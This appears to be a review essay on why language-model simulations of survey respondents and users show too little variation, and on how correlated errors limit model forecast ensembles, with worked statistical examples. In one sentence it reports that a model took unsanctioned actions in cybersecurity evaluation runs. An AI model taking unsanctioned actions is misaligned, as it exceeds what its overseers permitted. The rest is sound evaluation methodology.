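Researchers sometimes ask a model to answer a survey as hundreds of different people would. If the answers vary too little, the survey understates minority responses. Suppose 22% of people in every demographic group have visited an emergency room. If the model always gives the most likely answer for each person, every simulated person answers no and the survey shows 0%. If it only sharpens the probabilities, as a temperature of 0.5 would, the survey shows about 7%. But if the 22% were all the members of certain groups, and nobody else had visited one, the most likely answers would give the right total. The understatement is therefore greatest for experiences and opinions that a person's profile doesn't predict.

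*Marginal Fidelity Does Not Establish User Simulation in Demographic Synthetic Survey Panels* (Doudkin, 2026) found minority answers disappearing in this way. Each simulated person had four characteristics, such as age and region, and picked every option that applied from a list. The main analysis used three questions from two surveys and up to five models, with panels of up to 500 simulated people. In 66 of the 128 combinations of model and option, no simulated person picked the option. With two of five models, no simulated American reported visiting an emergency room, compared with 22.1% of real respondents. With two of three models, no simulated German named immigration as an important issue, compared with 23% of real respondents.

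These panels contained only 57 to 120 distinct profiles, so the answers were clustered. Even so, at a rate of 22.1%, the chance that 57 independent answers would include no visit is less than one in a million. The evidence is weaker for rare experiences. No simulated American had recently had a child, but at the real rate of 2.5%, 57 independent answers would include no such case 24% of the time.

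Doudkin also asked the models for the probability that each person would pick each option. This left no option empty, but almost any set of positive numbers would do the same. More usefully, the average error fell by 4.5 to 7.3 percentage points in all eight comparisons where people could pick as many options as they liked. In the German survey, which allowed at most two, two models gave probabilities that added up to more than 600%, compared with 192% for real respondents, and those models' errors grew.

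Asking a model directly for the population's percentages, without simulating anyone, gave an average error of 6.3 points, compared with 12.4 points for the matching panels. A panel that reproduces a survey's totals is therefore not evidence that the model can simulate individuals.

Predictions can also legitimately vary less than people do when a model is asked for each person's most likely answer. *Large Language Models Substantially Compress Well-Being Dispersion* (Powdthavee, 2026) gave six current models the profiles of 93,901 survey respondents from 66 countries and territories, and asked them to predict each person's most likely life satisfaction from 1 to 10. Within income groups, the real answers had an average standard deviation of 2.17. The average for the models' predictions was 24% to 60% lower, ranging from 0.86 for GPT-5.6 Luna to 1.64 for Gemini 3.8 Flash. The models placed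 very low and very high satisfaction in roughly the right income groups but often misjudged how common they were.

However, best guesses should vary less than the real answers. If a profile explains a quarter of the variance in satisfaction, even perfect predictions of the average for each profile have only half the standard deviation of the real answers. Powdthavee found that ordinary regression models fitted to the survey also compressed the spread. Measuring under-dispersion would require several possible answers per profile, instead of one best guess, and a comparison with the answers of people who share that profile.

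Few studies have checked spread. *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* (2025) reviewed 21 studies that used models to simulate people. Most compared averages with human data. Fewer compared variance, and those usually found too little in the models' answers. Xie, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the statistical realism of LLM-generated social science data*, found across seven datasets that models tend to reduce varied populations to simplified types. But narrowness is not inevitable, since one of the four small models that Skobelev and colleagues tested gave survey answers about as varied as people's.

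### Simulated users and other models

Developers also use models to play an AI agent's customers. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 such simulators with 451 people on 165 tasks. The simulators were too cooperative and too uniform in style, and showed little realistic frustration or ambiguity. Agents succeeded more often with the simulators than with people.

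A fixed discount would not correct this. *Lost in Simulation* (2026), a study with participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, found that simulated users made agents look worse than they were on hard tasks and better on moderately difficult ones. The simulated users were also poorer substitutes for speakers of African American Vernacular English and Indian English than for other groups.

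*Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) takes a more direct approach by sorting behaviours into clusters and comparing how common each cluster is among real and simulated users. A cluster found only among real users would reveal a behaviour that the simulated users lack, but only if the sample of real users is large enough to include it. A behaviour shown by one user in 500 has an 86% chance of appearing among 1,000 real users, but a behaviour shown by one in 100,000 has only a 1% chance.

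Evaluators may also treat results from one model as evidence about another, such as its next version. Samples from the first model can be too narrow or centred on the wrong behaviour. In the AI Security Institute's cybersecurity runs, Claude Mythos 5 took most of the unsanctioned actions, while five other models took none. More runs of those five would have given little information about Mythos 5. Inferences from one model to another are the easiest to check, because anyone with access to the second model can sample it on the same prompts.

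### Do different models make different mistakes?

When language models forecast events, averaging their forecasts helps to the extent that their errors differ. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) measured the correlation between models' errors on 568 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, a forecasting website. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro each gave a probability for every question, and the error was that probability minus the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't). The correlation was 0.82 for GPT-4o and Claude, 0.75 for GPT-4o and Gemini, and 0.74 for Claude and Gemini, an average of 0.77.

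All the questions had already resolved, so the models might have learned some answers in training. Spiro flagged 154 questions on which all three models were correct with more than 95% confidence. On the other 414, the average correlation was 0.78, so leaks of this kind do not explain the result. The check would miss answers that only one model had learned, but those would tend to lower the correlation.

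The correlation alone does not support Spiro's conclusion that the three models act as a single oracle with noise, because their errors are all measured against the same outcome. Suppose every event has a 50% chance of happening that no one can forecast more accurately, and each model's forecast is 50% plus an independent mistake with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. The outcome contributes 0.25 to the variance of each error, and the model's own mistake contributes 0.01. The correlation between two models' errors is then 0.25/0.26, or 0.96, even though their mistakes are unrelated.

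Spiro contrasts 0.77 with correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters, but the human figures come from earlier work. A fairer comparison would use people's errors on the same questions. The direction of the errors is better evidence of a shared mistake, since all three models overestimated the chance of "yes", by 7 to 14 points on average.

### The floor on averaged errors

Suppose N forecasts have errors with the same variance σ², and let ρ now stand for the correlation between any two models' errors. By the same derivation as for the design effect, the average error has variance (σ²/N) × (1 + (N − 1)ρ), which equals

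σ²[ρ + (1 − ρ)/N].

The second term shrinks as N grows, but the first doesn't change, so the variance of the average cannot fall below ρσ². The table shows the result for ρ = 0.77 and σ² = 1.

| Forecasts averaged | Variance if ρ = 0 | Variance if ρ = 0.77 | Equivalent independent forecasts if ρ = 0.77 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.85 | 1.18 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.79 | 1.26 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.77 | 1.29 |
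| No limit | 0 | 0.77 | 1.30 |

The three-model ensemble has an effective size of 1.18. Spiro gives 1.3, which is the limit for infinitely many models. Even at that limit, averaging would reduce the standard error by only 12% compared with a single forecast. The formula also leaves out any average bias that the models share, which averaging does not remove.

Averaging can still be worthwhile, because part of the floor is chance in the outcomes, which no forecaster could remove. The Brier score is the average squared error of probability forecasts, so lower is better. Claude had the best score of the three models, at 0.161, and Spiro's figures imply that the average of all three forecasts would score about 0.15. The Metaculus community scored 0.084, which suggests that much of the models' error was avoidable with the information available to people following the questions.

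A similar floor applies when models vote on yes-or-no answers. Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026), in *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model*, assume that each model has a normally distributed score that determines whether it is wrong, and that every pair of scores has the same correlation. If each model is right 80% of the time and the correlation is 0.5, the best possible combination of infinitely many models is still wrong about 12% of the time.

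### Which models should make the forecasts?

Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, asked how to divide five forecasts per question among five models. On 113 questions from a Metaculus tournament, the best division was two forecasts from a model fine-tuned for forecasting, one each from Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4, and none from Kimi K2.5. Grok 4 ranked third in accuracy on its own, but its forecasts differed more from those of the other leading models. Leaving out Grok 4 lowered the score by about 1.7 points, on a scale where always answering 50% scores 0 and perfect foresight scores 100. Leaving out GPT-5 or Gemini lowered it by less than 0.1 points.

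The best budget never went to a single model because the study allowed at most three of the five forecasts to come from any one model. The scoring also favoured spreading the budget. According to the paper's formulas, each model's contribution was the average of three forecasts, whatever its share of the five. The winning combination of four models therefore used 12 forecasts, while a combination of two used six. The team, who work at the forecasting company Mantic, also chose the best of 101 combinations on the same questions they used for scoring, and report no confidence intervals. Grok 4's contribution is plausible, but the study doesn't establish how much better a mix of models is than five forecasts from the best model.

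For squared error, the benefit of disagreement can be calculated exactly. The squared error of an average forecast equals the members' average squared error minus their average squared distance from the average forecast. If two models give 0.6 and 0.8 for an event that happens, their squared errors are 0.16 and 0.04, which average 0.10. Their average forecast, 0.7, has a squared error of 0.09, which is lower by 0.01 because they disagree. If they had instead given 0.4 and 1.0, they would have disagreed much more, but the average forecast and its error would have been the same. More disagreement helps only if it isn't offset by larger errors in the individual forecasts.

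### The same problem in disease forecasting

Ensembles of disease models have correlated errors too. *Not All Accuracy Is Equal* (Dudley and Eisenberg, 2026) studied forecasts submitted to a COVID-19 project of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The average correlation between the errors of different models was about 0.60. Between April 2020 and November 2021, the ensemble combined 28 models. Its error was 0.66 times that of a baseline that repeats the latest observation, compared with 0.67 for the best single model and 0.87 for the median one. The ensemble was only slightly better than the best model, but nobody knew in advance which model would be best.

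Dudley and Eisenberg argue that independent errors would have made a far better ensemble. They take 28 unbiased models, each with 0.95 times the baseline error, and mistakenly divide by 28 to get about 0.03 times the baseline error. As they say themselves, averaging N independent errors divides the *variance* by N, so the typical error falls by a factor of √N. The correct result is 0.95/√28, or about 0.18 times the baseline error.

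The variance formula gives a more realistic prediction. With ρ = 0.60 and 28 models, the average forecast's error is √(0.60 + 0.40/28) = 0.78 times that of one model. If each model is as accurate as the median one, the predicted value is 0.78 × 0.87 = 0.68, close to the observed 0.66. The match may be partly luck, because the correlations come from forecasts of cases and the accuracy figures from forecasts of deaths.

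### Which weather tests carry over?

The spread–skill ratio does not work for probability forecasts. A weather ensemble's members are possible outcomes, such as 23 °C, while a language model's forecast is usually a probability. If three models correctly give a fair coin a 50% chance of heads, their spread is zero and their error is always 0.5, so the ratio is zero even though the forecasts are perfect. Calibration is a better test. If forecasts are well calibrated, about 20% of the events given a 20% chance should happen. In Spiro's data, the average gap between stated probabilities and observed frequencies was 8 to 15 percentage points.

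A rank histogram would work for simulated people who give numerical answers. A researcher could sample nine life-satisfaction scores for each profile and record where the real person's score falls among them, breaking ties at random.

For rare harms, this test is almost useless. Suppose simulated conversations turn harmful once in 10,000 times and real ones once in 1,000. With nine simulated conversations for each real one, nearly every comparison is a tie between harmless conversations. The real conversation ranks as most harmful 10.08% of the time, compared with 10% if the two rates were equal, and detecting that difference reliably would take more than half a million comparisons. Counting harmful conversations is far more efficient, since 10,000 real conversations would contain about ten, while the simulations predict only one.

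Counting is a version of the fidelity test that researchers apply to simulated weather, and it needs observed outcomes from deployment, which are scarce for rare harms. Suppose a test predicts a rate of one in 100,000 but the true rate is one in 10,000. If reviewers read 10,000 randomly chosen conversations, there is a 37% chance that none is harmful. Finding one would be only weak evidence against the prediction, because the predicted rate gives a 10% chance of at least one. In 100,000 conversations, they would find ten harmful ones on average, compared with the one predicted, which would be clear evidence. A popular model produces that many conversations quickly, but someone has to judge them, and some harms only happen after the conversation ends.

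A record of one model version's behaviour may not apply to the next. Developers could do the equivalent of a reforecast by running the new version on logged prompts from real users. This works for single replies but less well for long conversations, because users might have responded differently to the new version's answers.

Checking common behaviours is easier than checking rare ones but doesn't replace it. A simulation might match how often real users complain or change the subject and still be wrong about harm. *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* (Li and Ji, 2026) reports a similar problem, using an experiment with 59,508 people from 62 countries. How closely simulated responses matched the statistics of human ones was only weakly related to how well they predicted the interventions' effects. Choosing models and prompts for their realism sometimes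 made those predictions worse.

### Why evaluators can't simply widen the spread

Weather forecasters can widen an ensemble by multiplying each member's distance from the ensemble mean, but text has no mean and no obvious direction to stretch it in. One could stretch the embeddings of a set of refusals, but the new points need not correspond to sensible text, let alone to answers that people or other models would give. If all the refusals are identical, there is no distance to multiply. Raising the temperature produces more varied text, but it redistributes probability according to the model's own token probabilities, without using any information about which outcomes the samples missed.

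Even numerical answers are hard to rescale. To match the human spread in life satisfaction, an evaluator would have to multiply the distance of each GPT-5.6 Luna prediction from the mean by about 2.5. With a mean of 7, a prediction of 9 would become 12 on a scale that ends at 10. An evaluator could multiply a simulated percentage of 7% by about three to match a real 22%, but an answer that no simulated person gave would stay at 0% under any multiplier.

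The nearest equivalent for language models is to fine-tune them on real outcomes, as Skobelev and colleagues did with survey answers. Diversity also improved for respondents whose answers they had not used in training. For rare harms, fine-tuning would need the same scarce deployment outcomes as a fidelity test.
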